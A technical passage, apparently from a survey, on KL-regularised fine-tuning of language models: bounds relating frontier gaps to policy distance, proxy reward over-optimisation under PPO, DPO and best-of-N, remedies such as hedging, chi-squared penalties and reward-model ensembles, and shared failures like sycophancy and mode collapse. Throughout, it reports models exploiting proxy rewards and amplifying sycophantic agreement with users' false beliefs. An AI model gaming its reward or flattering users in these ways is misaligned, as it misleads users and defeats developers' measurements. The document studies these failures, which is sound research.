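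For example, suppose the tilted policy answers a prompt in English or French with equal probability, and π answers in English 75% of the time. Within each language the two policies are identical, and English and French answers differ at every position. The KL divergence is 0.131 nats however long the answers are, because the policies differ only in the choice of language. But turning one policy into the other means changing the language of a quarter of the answers, so W₁ is 125 tokens for 500-token answers. The general bound is close to this, at 128 tokens, whereas Marton's bound would be 5.7.

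Results for dependent sequences need a limit on how much one token can affect later ones. Kontorovich and Raginsky prove a version in which each position contributes according to its influence on later positions. If changing any token, in any context, changes at most k tokens on average, including itself, their theorem gives k times Marton's bound. For 500 tokens, this is no better than the general bound once k exceeds about 22. A token that determines the language, or the method for solving a mathematics problem, easily changes more tokens than that.

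*Transportation cost-information inequalities and applications to random dynamical systems and diffusions* uses another condition, which requires the combined influence of all earlier positions on the next one to be less than 1. A story that mentions its main character's name twice already violates this condition, because the first mention determines the second. *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding* (2012) describes Marton's later results for dependent variables, but these bound W₂ in Euclidean space, so they have the same problem with text as Talagrand's inequality.

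For language models, then, the safe choice is the general bound with a bounded distance. Marton's inequality could still help compare policies that differ only in local habits such as spelling or punctuation, if someone showed that these habits don't affect the rest of the response.

### When λ is small

A policy with a small frontier gap can still be far from the optimal policy if λ is also small. Suppose the reference policy chooses equally between two responses with rewards of 1 and 0.99. The tilted policy with λ = 0.0022 gives the better response 99% of the time. A policy that gives the worse response 99% of the time has the same divergence from the reference and a reward only 0.0098 lower. But ε/λ is 4.5 nats, and the total variation between the two policies is 0.98. If people don't care about a difference of 0.01, a developer has no reason to prefer either policy, even though the two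 almost never give the same answer.

The relevant λ is the slope of the frontier at the policy's KL. This slope may differ greatly from the coefficient in the training objective. For example, a run with a coefficient of 0.001 that stops early can end at a KL where the slope is hundreds of times larger. Dividing the final policy's frontier gap by 0.001 would then greatly exaggerate its distance from the tilted policy at the same KL.

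At the end of the frontier, where λ reaches zero, two policies can both have no frontier gap and still have no responses in common. If the reference chooses equally among four responses and only A and B earn a reward, always answering A and always answering B both earn the maximum. The horizontal version of the formula still works here. Each policy uses log 4 nats to earn a reward that needs only log 2, and the excess of 0.693 nats is its divergence from the optimal policy, which splits its answers evenly between A and B. For a model trained until it almost always succeeds, wasted KL is therefore a better guide than lost reward to how close the model is to the optimal policy.

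### Averages over prompts and tokens

Mroueh defines the KL budget as an average over prompts. With one λ for all prompts, the formula still holds if every term is an average, but the KL can be large on a few prompts even when the average is small. An average of 0.02 nats could mean 0.02 nats on every prompt, or 2 nats on one prompt in a hundred and zero on the rest. Since KL is never negative, this average allows at most one prompt in a hundred to have a KL of 2 nats or more. That limit may be reassuring for a general-purpose chatbot, but not for a user whose questions all come from the affected one percent.

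Yang and colleagues avoid the problem by stating their result separately for each prompt. Applying it requires estimating the frontier and the policy's reward on every prompt of interest, and reward differences are much harder to measure on a single prompt than on average over thousands.

The average can also make a policy look suboptimal when it is optimal for each prompt. In the example with two prompts, one of which had rewards half as large, the policy with equal KL caps was optimal for each prompt under its cap but gained 0.174 on average instead of 0.189. Dividing the difference by the common λ of 0.274 gives an average KL divergence of about 0.055 nats from the tilted policy. This divergence comes entirely from how the policy divides its KL between the prompts.

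Averaging the KL over tokens is riskier, because the average can be small when the total is large. The theorem by Yang and colleagues on best-of-N, and its extension in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, show that the KL from the tilted policy, divided by the response length, tends to zero as the length grows. Suppose a response contains 500 independent choices between two equally good words. The tilted policy picks the first word 50% of the time, and π picks it 60% of the time. The KL is only 0.02 nats per token, but it adds up to 10 nats over the response. The total variation between the policies is about 0.98, so counting how often the first word was picked in a single response is nearly always enough to tell which policy wrote it.

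At the same time, a coupling can make the two policies' responses agree at 90% of positions. Because the choices are independent, Marton's inequality applies, and it bounds the disagreement at almost exactly 10% of tokens. In this example, policies that are close per token give similar but seldom identical responses. When tokens are dependent, the responses may not even be similar. In the English and French example, the KL is less than 0.0003 nats per token, yet a quarter of the answers have to change language.

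### The two directions of KL

The frontier gap determines KL(π‖π_λ), but the theorem in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* bounds KL(π_λ‖π). Total variation is symmetric, so Pinsker's inequality can bound it using either divergence. For soft best-of-100 at λ = 0.336, the theorem's bound of 0.018 nats guarantees a total variation of at most 0.095.

The two divergences can still be very different. If π never writes a response that the tilted policy writes 1% of the time, but otherwise matches it, KL(π‖π_λ) is 0.01 nats and KL(π_λ‖π) is infinite. A policy very close to the frontier may therefore be missing some of the tilted policy's rarer responses.

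Suppose that π follows the tilted policy 99.9% of the time and otherwise writes a particular string of 100 random tokens, which earns no reward and has a probability of about exp(−1,000) under the reference. KL(π_λ‖π) is only 0.001 nats, but KL(π‖π_λ) is about 1 nat. A bound like the one for soft best-of-N could be tiny for this policy, even though it is well below the frontier. In the three-response example, the policy's KL divergence from the reference would rise to 1.42 nats because of this string. The frontier reward at that divergence is about 0.57, but the policy's reward would stay at about 0.32.

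So a policy near the frontier is also near the optimal policy when ε is small compared with λ, but a policy far from the frontier may still behave much like the optimal one. The policy in this example has a total variation of only 0.001 from the tilted policy. Some of the shortfall that researchers measure in trained models could come from rare, very improbable responses like these, which add a lot to KL but hardly affect what users see.

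### From close policies to close rewards

The limit on reward gain for bounded rewards applies to any two policies, so their expected rewards differ by at most the width of the reward range times the total variation between the policies. For best-of-4 and the tilted policy, the width is 0.804 and the total variation is 0.305, so the expected rewards can differ by up to 0.245. The actual difference is 0.079. This guarantee doesn't hold when rewards have no upper limit, as the heavy-tailed example showed.

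Total variation also makes it possible to compare two near-optimal policies with each other. KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, but total variation does. If π₁ and π₂ have the same KL from the reference and frontier gaps of ε₁ and ε₂, then

TV(π₁, π₂) ≤ √(ε₁/(2λ)) + √(ε₂/(2λ)).

With λ = 0.336 and gaps of 0.001, the limit is 0.077, so the probability of any type of response differs by at most 7.7 percentage points between the two policies. This holds even if one policy came from PPO and the other from distillation, provided both gaps are measured using the same reward and reference policy.

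Two policies on the frontier can be far apart if their KLs differ. In the three-response example, the tilted policies at λ = 0.336 and λ = 0.2 both have a frontier gap of zero, but the total variation distance between them is 0.364. Using one λ for both policies, and replacing each ε with that policy's shortfall from the maximum penalised objective at that λ, covers such cases. The shortfall is at least as large as the frontier gap, and it grows as the policy's KL moves away from that of π_λ.

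## What happens to the frontier when the reward is only a proxy?

The frontier ranks policies by the score being optimised. When that score is only a proxy, every result about the frontier still holds for the proxy reward, but a policy on the frontier can have a lower true reward than one well below the frontier.

### An experiment with a stand-in for people

Measuring this requires the true reward of many policies, and asking people to judge them all is expensive. In 2022, Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the true reward. They had this model label 100,000 pairs of responses and used 90% of the labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 for each proxy, using PPO or best-of-N, and scored the results with both the proxy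 and the 6-billion-parameter model.

The proxy score kept rising with KL, whereas the true score rose, peaked and fell. With d = √KL, these formulas fitted the gain in true score:

best-of-N: d(a − b·d)

PPO: d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at four times the KL of its peak. The PPO curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, or about 6 nats, and the formula then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

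Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the true score fell more slowly. Training on more comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance, whatever their size. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, started from a higher true score and gained less, but its true score peaked at almost the same KL.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 sampling chose the answer "A sponge". Best-of-100 chose a description of a tornado, which had a higher proxy score (0.90 against 0.23) but a lower true score (−0.34 against 0.48). The stand-in for the true reward was also imperfect, since it scored the best-of-30,000 answer, which was about a pothole, slightly above the sponge.

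Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty. Adding one raised the proxy score at a given KL, bringing the policy closer to the proxy's frontier, but the true score at that KL did not measurably improve, so the gap between the two scores widened. The penalty had about the same effect on the true score as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

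### Why random noise isn't enough

Suppose the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed under the reference policy, with variances σ² and τ². Tilting by the proxy raises the average true reward by σ²/λ, at a KL of (σ² + τ²)/(2λ²). The gain in true reward is therefore

√(2σ²KL) · √(σ²/(σ² + τ²)).

The first factor is the frontier for the true reward. If the noise has the same variance as the true reward, the policy gets only 71% of the possible gain at every KL, but the true reward never falls.

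Gao and colleagues make a similar argument and conclude that most of the fall must come from responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length, and optimisation then produces answers that are far too long.

Collecting fresh comparisons from the updated policy should help with such errors. If a and b stay the same and the distance d adds up across rounds, splitting a PPO run into k rounds with a new proxy each time adds b·d·log k to the true score. Gao and colleagues derived this from their fitted curve but did not test it.

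### Over-optimisation in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it can still over-optimise. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They compared DPO with the related methods IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions, and tried seven values of λ for each method. GPT-4 judged the summaries against human-written ones.

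For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. Runs with small KL penalties often did best after only a quarter of the training data. The 1-billion-parameter model started to get worse almost immediately, while the largest model showed little or no decline with IPO.

The PPO formula from Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in √KL, the form of the best-of-N formula, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a rise and fall in win rate, but they don't show that DPO follows the same law as PPO.

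Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to responses missing from the comparisons, because the DPO loss can leave their probabilities unconstrained. In a small artificial task, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

Neither training loss nor accuracy at predicting preferences was a good guide to the win rate of models of a given size. A developer who tracks only these two metrics could easily miss the peak in win rate.

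### How errors enter the tilted policy

Let r be the true reward and e(y) the proxy's error on response y, so the proxy reward is r + e. The policy tilted by the proxy is then

π_proxy(y) = π_true(y) · exp(e(y)/λ) / A,

where π_true is the policy tilted by the true reward at the same λ, and A is the average of exp(e/λ) under π_true. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use this relation to give an exact formula for the loss of true reward:

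E_true[r] − E_proxy[r] = Cov_ref(r, w · [1 − exp(e/λ)/A]),

where w = π_true/π_ref.

We can see the effect by adding a fourth response to the three-response example. Its probability under the reference policy is 0.0001, which we subtract from the worst response's probability. Its true reward is 0, but the proxy scores it at 1.5. The proxy scores the other three responses correctly.

| λ | Probability of the over-scored response | Proxy reward | True reward | KL (nats) |
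|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 0.01% | 0.086 | 0.086 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.04% | 0.130 | 0.129 | 0.024 |
| 0.5 | 0.15% | 0.208 | 0.205 | 0.144 |
| 0.2 | 4.1% | 0.635 | 0.574 | 1.676 |
| 0.16 | 10.7% | 0.799 | 0.638 | 2.598 |
| 0.1 | 64.0% | 1.252 | 0.293 | 6.288 |
| 0.05 | 99.9% | 1.500 | 0.001 | 9.201 |

At λ = 0.1, tilting by the true reward would give this response a probability of about one in two million. The error multiplies its odds by exp(15), or 3.3 million. Lowering λ increases the true reward until λ reaches about 0.16, because the best response gains more than the bad one. The true reward peaks where its covariance with the proxy reward is zero under the tilted policy.

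The odds of an over-scored response grow exponentially with the error and with 1/λ. Monteiro Paes and colleagues say that the loss of true reward does too, but it levels off once the model almost always gives that response, and here it can't exceed 0.82.

The formula also compares policies at the same λ rather than the same KL. A proxy that doubles every true reward ranks every response correctly, but using it is equivalent to halving λ, so the "loss" is negative.

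A developer who has a more trusted measure can also test a proxy before training, by using that measure as the second reward in the covariance estimate. But 1,000 samples would include the over-scored response less than 10% of the time, and without it the proxy would look perfect.

### Errors with heavy tails

A KL budget may not limit a heavy-tailed reward, as the example with a reward threshold of 10,000 showed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that if the proxy's error is heavy-tailed and the true reward is light-tailed, a policy with a KL close to zero can have an arbitrarily high proxy reward but a true reward no higher than the reference policy's.

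Such a policy may do little harm. By Pinsker's inequality, a policy with a KL divergence of 0.0002 nats changes the probability of any type of response by at most one percentage point. If the true reward is bounded, its average can hardly change, even though the developer sees a huge improvement in the proxy reward.

The paper also shows that if the error is light-tailed and independent of an unbounded true reward, the true reward of the tilted policy grows without limit as λ falls. The independence condition is essential. In the four-response example, all the rewards are bounded, so their tails are as light as possible, but the true reward still collapses because the large error falls on a bad response.

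Scores from the reward model Starling 7B on 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normally distributed. A search for texts with unusually high scores found one that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. Llama was so unlikely to write this text that producing it 1% of the time would add over 13 nats of divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. Heavy tails therefore don't seem to explain over-optimisation in reward models like this one, though future rewards could have them.

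### Too many draws in best-of-N

Let ε² be the proxy's mean squared error on reference responses. Best-of-N makes no response more than N times as likely as it is under the reference model, so the mean squared error on the responses it returns is at most Nε², and the average size of the error is at most ε√N. With ε = 0.01, the bound on the average size is 0.1 at N = 100 and 1 at N = 10,000.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use this kind of argument to bound how far best-of-N falls short of a good comparison policy π\*. Apart from constant and logarithmic factors, and for rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall is at most

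C/N + ε√N,

where C is the average of π\*/π_ref over responses from π\*. The first term falls as N grows, because a good response is more likely to be in the sample. The second rises, because a badly over-scored one is too. The best N grows like ε^(−2/3) and leaves a shortfall of order ε^(2/3), while the best possible method would get it down to order ε. For ε = 0.001, ignoring constants, that is 0.01 against 0.001. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which best-of-N really does this badly. If no response is much more likely under π\* than under the reference, however, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is nearly optimal.

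In the four-response example, best-of-100 returns the over-scored response only 1% of the time. At a KL of 2.96 nats, best-of-100 has a true reward of 0.81, whereas the tilted policy has only 0.63. Best-of-100 has a lower proxy reward, 0.82 against 0.85, so it is below the proxy's frontier but much better for users.

Best-of-n does well here because it ignores how large the proxy's error is, but this can also be a weakness. If the proxy scored the bad response at 0.83, just above the best response, best-of-10,000 would still return the bad one 63% of the time, while the tilted policy at λ = 0.1 would write it only 0.2% of the time.

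### Hedging

A developer who has some true scores can use them to choose N. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call this hedging. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, converts proxy scores to percentiles and finds the setting at which the average true reward stops rising. It can tune N for best-of-N or λ for soft best-of-N, and it also works for their variant, best-of-Poisson, which draws N at random and nearly matches the tilted policy when rewards are uniformly distributed.

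Despite its name, the "Inevitability of Reward Hacking" theorem allows the true reward to rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise as optimization against the proxy increases. The true reward can also change direction more than once. Suppose it is 1 for responses between the 80th and 90th percentiles of the proxy and for the top 0.01%, and 0 for the rest. Best-of-N then has an average true reward of 0.10 at N = 1, 0.26 at N = 8, 0.01 at N = 100 and almost 1 at N = 100,000. Ruling out a second turning point requires a further condition, such as a true reward that changes direction at most once as the proxy percentile rises. Without such a condition, HedgeTune could settle on the wrong peak.

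Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and reversed the relation between proxy and true reward for the top 5%. From about N = 50, soft best-of-N with a tuned λ had a true reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-N. Because they created the error deliberately, the size of this improvement is weak evidence of how much tuning would help with real reward models. They also found over-optimisation with some proxies trained on noisy preference labels, and tuning λ avoided it there too.

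*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) examines when soft best-of-N is safer than ordinary best-of-N. Its bound for ordinary best-of-N depends on the proxy's largest error on any response. The bound for soft best-of-N uses a weighted average of the errors instead, but adds a term λ log C′, where 1/C′ is the probability of the truly best responses under the reference model. Smoothing therefore lowers the bound if the largest error is much larger than the rest.

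A lower bound on the possible loss would be stronger evidence than these upper bounds, which can be very loose. In the four-response example, the upper bound for best-of-N is at least 157, while the true reward can't fall by more than 0.82. Aminian and colleagues ran an experiment with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, using another language model as the judge. With a weak reward model, quality fell at large N, and smoothing reduced the decline.

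Drawing fewer samples can work better than smoothing. In the four-response example, best-of-10,000 has a true reward of 0.30, and soft best-of-N with λ = 0.16 raises it to about 0.64. Ordinary best-of-100 reaches 0.81 with a hundredth of the draws.

### Chi-squared regularisation

Another option is to replace the KL penalty with one that grows faster when a policy greatly raises the probability of a rare response. The chi-squared divergence is

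χ²(π‖π_ref) = ½ E_ref[(π/π_ref − 1)²].

With a penalty of κ per unit of χ², the optimal policy is

π(y) = π_ref(y) · max(0, (proxy(y) − c)/κ),

where c makes the probabilities sum to one. A response's weight now grows linearly with its score, as it does under the order-2 Rényi cap, instead of exponentially.

In the four-response example, κ = 0.033 gives c = 0.164. The best response gets a weight proportional to 0.05 × 0.656, and the over-scored response gets a weight proportional to 0.0001 × 1.336. The policy produces the over-scored response only 0.4% of the time and has a true reward of 0.82 at 2.99 nats. The KL-tilted policy produces it about 15% of the time at a similar divergence. The penalty still needs tuning, because the over-scored response would dominate here too if κ were small enough.

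Huang and colleagues turn this into a sampling method that estimates c from a set of reference responses, then accepts or rejects responses with probabilities based on the formula. For a suitable κ, its shortfall is of order ε√C, which matches the best possible rate. Once κ is fixed, drawing more samples cannot push performance below the guaranteed level. They also prove that a KL penalty can fail to achieve this rate, whatever its coefficient.

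Huang and colleagues tested the chi-squared method with Phi-3-Mini on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With a weak reward model and N = 8,192, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the reference, while the chi-squared method raised it by 0.9%, about the size of the reported uncertainty. With the largest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the chi-squared method by 12.4%. Many of the other differences weren't statistically significant. The comparison also favoured the chi-squared method, because they chose the best κ but kept N fixed for best-of-N.

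### Averaging reward models

Averaging several reward models reduces the errors they don't share. Suppose five models each over-score a different response in the way described above, and each scores the other four correctly. Averaging reduces each error from 1.5 to 0.3. At λ = 0.1, the tilted policy then writes one of the five bad responses about 0.005% of the time, compared with 64% for the single bad response with one model. If all five models over-score the same response, its average score is still 1.5 and its probability is still 64%.

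Averaging more reward models doesn't remove the error they share. If each model's error has a standard deviation of 1 and the errors have a correlation of 0.5 between models, the average of ten models has an error with a standard deviation of 0.74, and adding more models can't reduce it below about 0.71.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove the general result that, as the number of models n grows, the true reward of the policy tilted by their average approaches that of the policy tilted by the expected reward model. The difference shrinks like 1/√n. If the models are right on average, the limiting policy is the one tilted by the true reward. Otherwise, it keeps their common bias. The worst-case constant in front of 1/√n can be as large as exp(2M/λ)/λ, where M is the largest reward, so a developer can't use the theorem to determine how many models are enough.

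They ran no ensemble experiments themselves, but cite Coste and colleagues, who found that ensembles reduced over-optimisation, and Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that mistakes shared by the reward models remained. One likely reason is that developers often fine-tune all the reward models from the same base model. Using different base models and training data should therefore help more than repeating the same training run.

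### When people disagree

An ensemble can't correct an error caused by how developers combine people's preferences. Suppose 90% of people find response A better than B by 0.1 points, and the other 10% find B better by 2 points. B's average utility is 0.11 points higher. But a comparison records only which response a person chose, and a standard reward model pools everyone's choices into one score.

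Whether the pooled score favours the right response depends on how sharply people's choices reflect their utilities. Suppose each person chooses A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−s·u)), where u is that person's utility for A minus their utility for B, and s is the sharpness. At s = 1, the majority is nearly indifferent and chooses A only 52% of the time, while the minority usually chooses B. A wins 48% of all comparisons, so the pooled reward correctly favours B. At s = 50, almost everyone chooses the response they prefer. A wins 89% of comparisons, and its Bradley-Terry score is 2.1 points above B's. Tilting with λ = 0.5 multiplies A's odds against B by about 71.

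More consistent choices have made the result worse, because the minority's occasional disagreement no longer shows how strongly its members feel. With more comparisons of the same kind, we would only estimate the wrong reward more precisely.

The loss can be much larger in the worst case. Gölz and colleagues (2025) prove that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with sharpness. They use distortion in the social-choice sense, meaning the best achievable utility divided by the utility RLHF delivers. Oko and colleagues (ICLR 2026) reply that clipping the rewards changes this result.

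Clipping plausibly helps because it limits how much tilting can amplify a mistake. If all rewards lie in an interval of width b, tilting can change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most exp(b/λ). But clipping can't add information missing from the comparisons. In the example with A and B, it could narrow A's lead or create a tie, but it could not put B ahead. Doing so would require asking people how much they prefer a response, or modelling the two groups separately.

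## Must near-optimal methods share the same failures?

Near-optimal methods must share the optimum's common failures, but they can differ in rare ones. If two methods have the same reference policy, reward and λ, they also have the same optimum, the tilted policy. Any policy close enough to it must give a similar probability to every failure event, meaning any set of bad responses, such as flattery or false claims. If flattery is common under the optimum, and PPO and best-of-N both come close to that optimum, switching from PPO to best-of-N won't reduce flattery much.

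### A limit for each failure

Take a failure event with probability p under the tilted policy π_λ and probability a under a method's policy π. Now sort all responses into two groups, failures and everything else. Merging responses can't increase a KL divergence (the data processing inequality), so

a log(a/p) + (1−a) log[(1−a)/(1−p)] ≤ KL(π‖π_λ) = ε/λ.

The equality is the earlier formula for a policy's distance from the optimum, where ε is the frontier gap if π and π_λ have the same KL from the reference. If their KLs differ, ε is how far π falls short of the maximum penalised objective at λ.

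Suppose ε/λ is 0.02. At λ = 0.336, that is a gap of only 0.0067 in reward. The inequality then gives these limits:

| Failure's probability under the optimum | Lowest possible under π | Highest possible under π |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.046 | 0.165 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.036 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.012 |
| 0.000001 | 0 | 0.003 |

A failure that occurs half the time at the optimum must therefore remain common in every method this close to it. A failure with a probability below about 2% can disappear or become several times as common. A one-in-a-million failure could become almost 3,000 times as common, which matters if the failure is catastrophic.

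Pinsker's inequality gives a much looser bound for rare failures. Here it allows any probability to change by up to ten percentage points, so it would allow the 1% failure probability to rise to 11%.

The limits in the table are the tightest possible without further information about the policy. A policy can reach them by scaling the probabilities of all failures by one factor and those of all other responses by another. In the three-response example, best-of-4 nearly reaches its limit if the middle response is the failure. It produces that response 49.8% of the time, and the inequality allows at most 50.0% for its ε/λ of 0.236. The tilted policy with the same KL produces the response 19.3% of the time.

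The guarantee for soft best-of-N bounds the divergence in the other order, KL(π_λ‖π), so a failure that occurs under the optimum can't disappear completely. With a bound of 0.02 nats, a failure with a probability of 1% under the optimum must have a probability between about 0.05% and 4.4% under π. *TMPO* (2026) uses this order to train diffusion models for a similar reason, to stop the trained model from dropping outputs that its target produces.

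### The cost of removing a failure

Setting a = 0 in the inequality shows that a policy that never commits the failure is at least −log(1−p) nats from the tilted policy. Removing the failure therefore lowers the penalised objective by at least

−λ log(1−p).

A developer can achieve this minimum by drawing from the tilted policy and redrawing whenever the response is a failure.

At λ = 0.336, removing a failure with a probability of 1% lowers the penalised objective by 0.003, and removing one with a probability of 50% lowers it by 0.23. In the three-response example, the tilted policy's penalised objective is only 0.09 higher than the reference policy's. A method that removed a failure with a probability of 50% would therefore have a lower penalised objective than the reference policy, which has had no fine-tuning. The failure may still be worth removing, since the objective may not include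 the harm it does. But a better optimiser won't remove it, so the developer has to change the reward or the reference policy, or add a constraint.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study a weaker constraint, that fine-tuning must not make a model agree with users' false beliefs more often than the reference does. They prove that exactly one policy satisfies it while staying as close as possible to the tilted policy. That policy is itself a tilted policy, for a reward that subtracts a fixed penalty from every response that agrees with the false belief. The penalty is

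λ log(m₁/m₀),

where m₁ is the reference policy's average of exp(r/λ) over agreeing responses and m₀ is its average over the rest. If m₁ is smaller than m₀, no penalty is needed.

Suppose tilting raises the rate of agreement from 20% to 40%, which multiplies the odds by 2.67. The penalty is then 0.98λ. Bringing the rate back to 20% lowers the original penalised objective by only 0.09λ, while eliminating agreement altogether would lower it by 0.51λ. However, the correction requires a reliable way to detect agreement during training. Shapira and colleagues warn that the policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, and they have not tested the correction in training.

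### When the argument fails

The argument requires both methods to have the same optimum, but a small difference between rewards can change the optimum completely. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two responses equally likely under the reference. If λ is 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one response more than 10^43 times as likely as the other at the optimum.

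Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained reward models that differed only in their random seeds. The models were about equally accurate on ordinary validation data, but when two had different pretraining seeds, their top-ranked responses in best-of-16 differed more than half the time.

Different reward models can still lead to the same failure. Eisenstein and colleagues also trained a chat assistant by RLHF with each of five reward models in turn, and with their average. With three of the five, and with the average, about half of the assistant's answers were lists. In the preference data, lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers. These reward models had different optimal policies, but they had all learned to overrate lists.

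Changing the reference policy changes the optimum too, because the tilted policy keeps flaws in the reference that the reward doesn't measure. The optimum also depends on λ. In the three-response example, lowering λ from 0.336 to 0.2 reduces the probability of the worst response from 47% to 19%.

The inequality still holds when a, p and ε/λ are averages over prompts, so it limits the average failure rate. But the average KL can be small even when a few prompts have a large KL. On a prompt where the KL is 2 nats, a method could completely avoid a failure that occurs 86% of the time under the optimum.

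Finally, the trained policies measured so far are too far from the frontier for the inequality to be very useful. At 2.1 nats, the minimum distance calculated earlier for a GRPO policy, a method could avoid any failure that occurs less than 88% of the time under the optimal policy.

### Loss of diversity

Fine-tuned models often give less varied answers than the models they started from. No single response shows this fault, so it isn't a failure event. But if the optimal policy lacks variety, all policies close to it will too.

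GX-Chen and colleagues (ICLR 2026) argue that near-optimal methods often must share the same failures. Suppose one good response has a reward of 1 and another has a reward of 0.75, but the better one is 6.7 times rarer under the reference. The tilted policy gives them equal probabilities only at λ = 0.13. A larger λ favours the more common response and a smaller λ favours the better one, so at a very small λ the policy almost never gives the other response. If both earn the same reward, as two correct answers to a mathematics problem usually do, fine-tuning leaves their ratio at 6.7 for every λ.

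*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) reaches the apparently opposite conclusion that a KL penalty prevents collapse, because the optimum gives every response a nonzero probability if the reference does. Both results are correct, because a response with a probability of 10^−43 is still possible, but no user will ever see it.

GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer with either 1 or 2, giving both the same reward. All but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single number, usually 1, which the original model already favoured. With equal rewards, the optimal tilted policy would keep the original model's preference, so if that model chose 1 in 60% of its valid answers, the tilted policy would too. Unless the original preference was extreme, the runs must have drifted away from the optimum.

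Such drift is easy because it barely lowers the penalised objective. Dropping a correct answer that has probability p lowers the objective by −λ log(1−p), which is also the divergence penalty for removing a failure of the same probability. With λ = 0.001, the smallest value in the experiment, dropping one of two equally likely answers lowers the objective by 0.0007. Two policies could therefore have almost the same objective and never give the same answer. At λ = 0 the penalty disappears, and there are many optima.

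Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why training drifts towards the more common answer. They analyse exact gradient ascent on expected reward for a policy with one adjustable number per outcome. The log-odds of outcome 1 over outcome 2 change at the rate

p₁a₁ − p₂a₂,

where p is an outcome's current probability and a is its reward minus the policy's current average. Two correct answers have the same a, so the more common one gains faster.

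For example, suppose a policy gives two correct answers 30% and 20% of the time and a wrong one 50% of the time. The equation implies that the split between the correct answers will shift from 60:40 to about 93:7 by the time the error rate falls to 0.1%. The tilted policy would keep the split at 60:40.

With a KL penalty, the only optimum is the tilted policy. For an exact optimiser, Sinha and colleagues therefore go too far when they call collapse inevitable and say that the penalty merely opposes it. Without a penalty, their result agrees with the earlier observation in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) that maximising reward alone collapses the distribution. With a very small penalty, the pull towards the tilted policy may be too weak to matter in a real run.

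These failures can also occur without sampling noise. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several penalties in a small artificial task, using exact expected rewards. The standard penalties either reduced accuracy or changed the mix of correct answers more than a penalty designed to preserve that mix.

Methods can therefore lose diversity in the same way because their training dynamics are similar, even if they are not near the optimum. In another experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues, a 1.7-billion-parameter model learned to answer creative prompts using either GRPO or RLOO, a related method that compares each response's score with the average of the others. A measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.220 to 0.193 with GRPO and to 0.192 with RLOO. But variety in wording rose with both methods, and the number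 of distinct answers hardly changed. The two algorithms had similar effects, although whether the model lost much diversity overall is debatable.

As a remedy, GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the target. They raise the reward of each good response according to how rare it is under the reference, so that all good responses have the same probability at the optimum. In the task with two numbers, many runs then produced both numbers about equally often.

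### Experiments with different methods

Shapira and colleagues give the best evidence on whether different methods share a particular failure, in this case sycophancy. They prove that the tilted policy is more sycophantic than the reference exactly when agreeing responses have a higher average exp(r/λ) than the others. For best-of-N with continuously varying rewards, the condition is the same except that U^(N−1) replaces exp(r/λ), where U is a response's reward percentile. If agreement is especially common among the highest-scoring responses, strong optimisation by either method will usually make it more common overall.

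One of the two conditions can also hold without the other. If the failure is the middle response in the three-response example, best-of-4 makes it much more common than under the reference, while the tilted policy with the same KL makes it slightly rarer.

To see how often real reward models favour sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues wrote prompts in which the user expresses a false belief. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. On those prompts, best-of-N became more sycophantic as N increased, and on the others it became less so. The model was also more sycophantic overall after PPO training. Both methods can therefore amplify the same fault, but the experiment doesn't compare their failure rates at the same KL.

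Comparisons of PPO and DPO show larger differences. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used the same preference data for both. PPO did better on average, with the largest advantages in reasoning, coding and safety, while factuality and instruction following were about the same. The PPO models were also much more likely to work through mathematics problems step by step.

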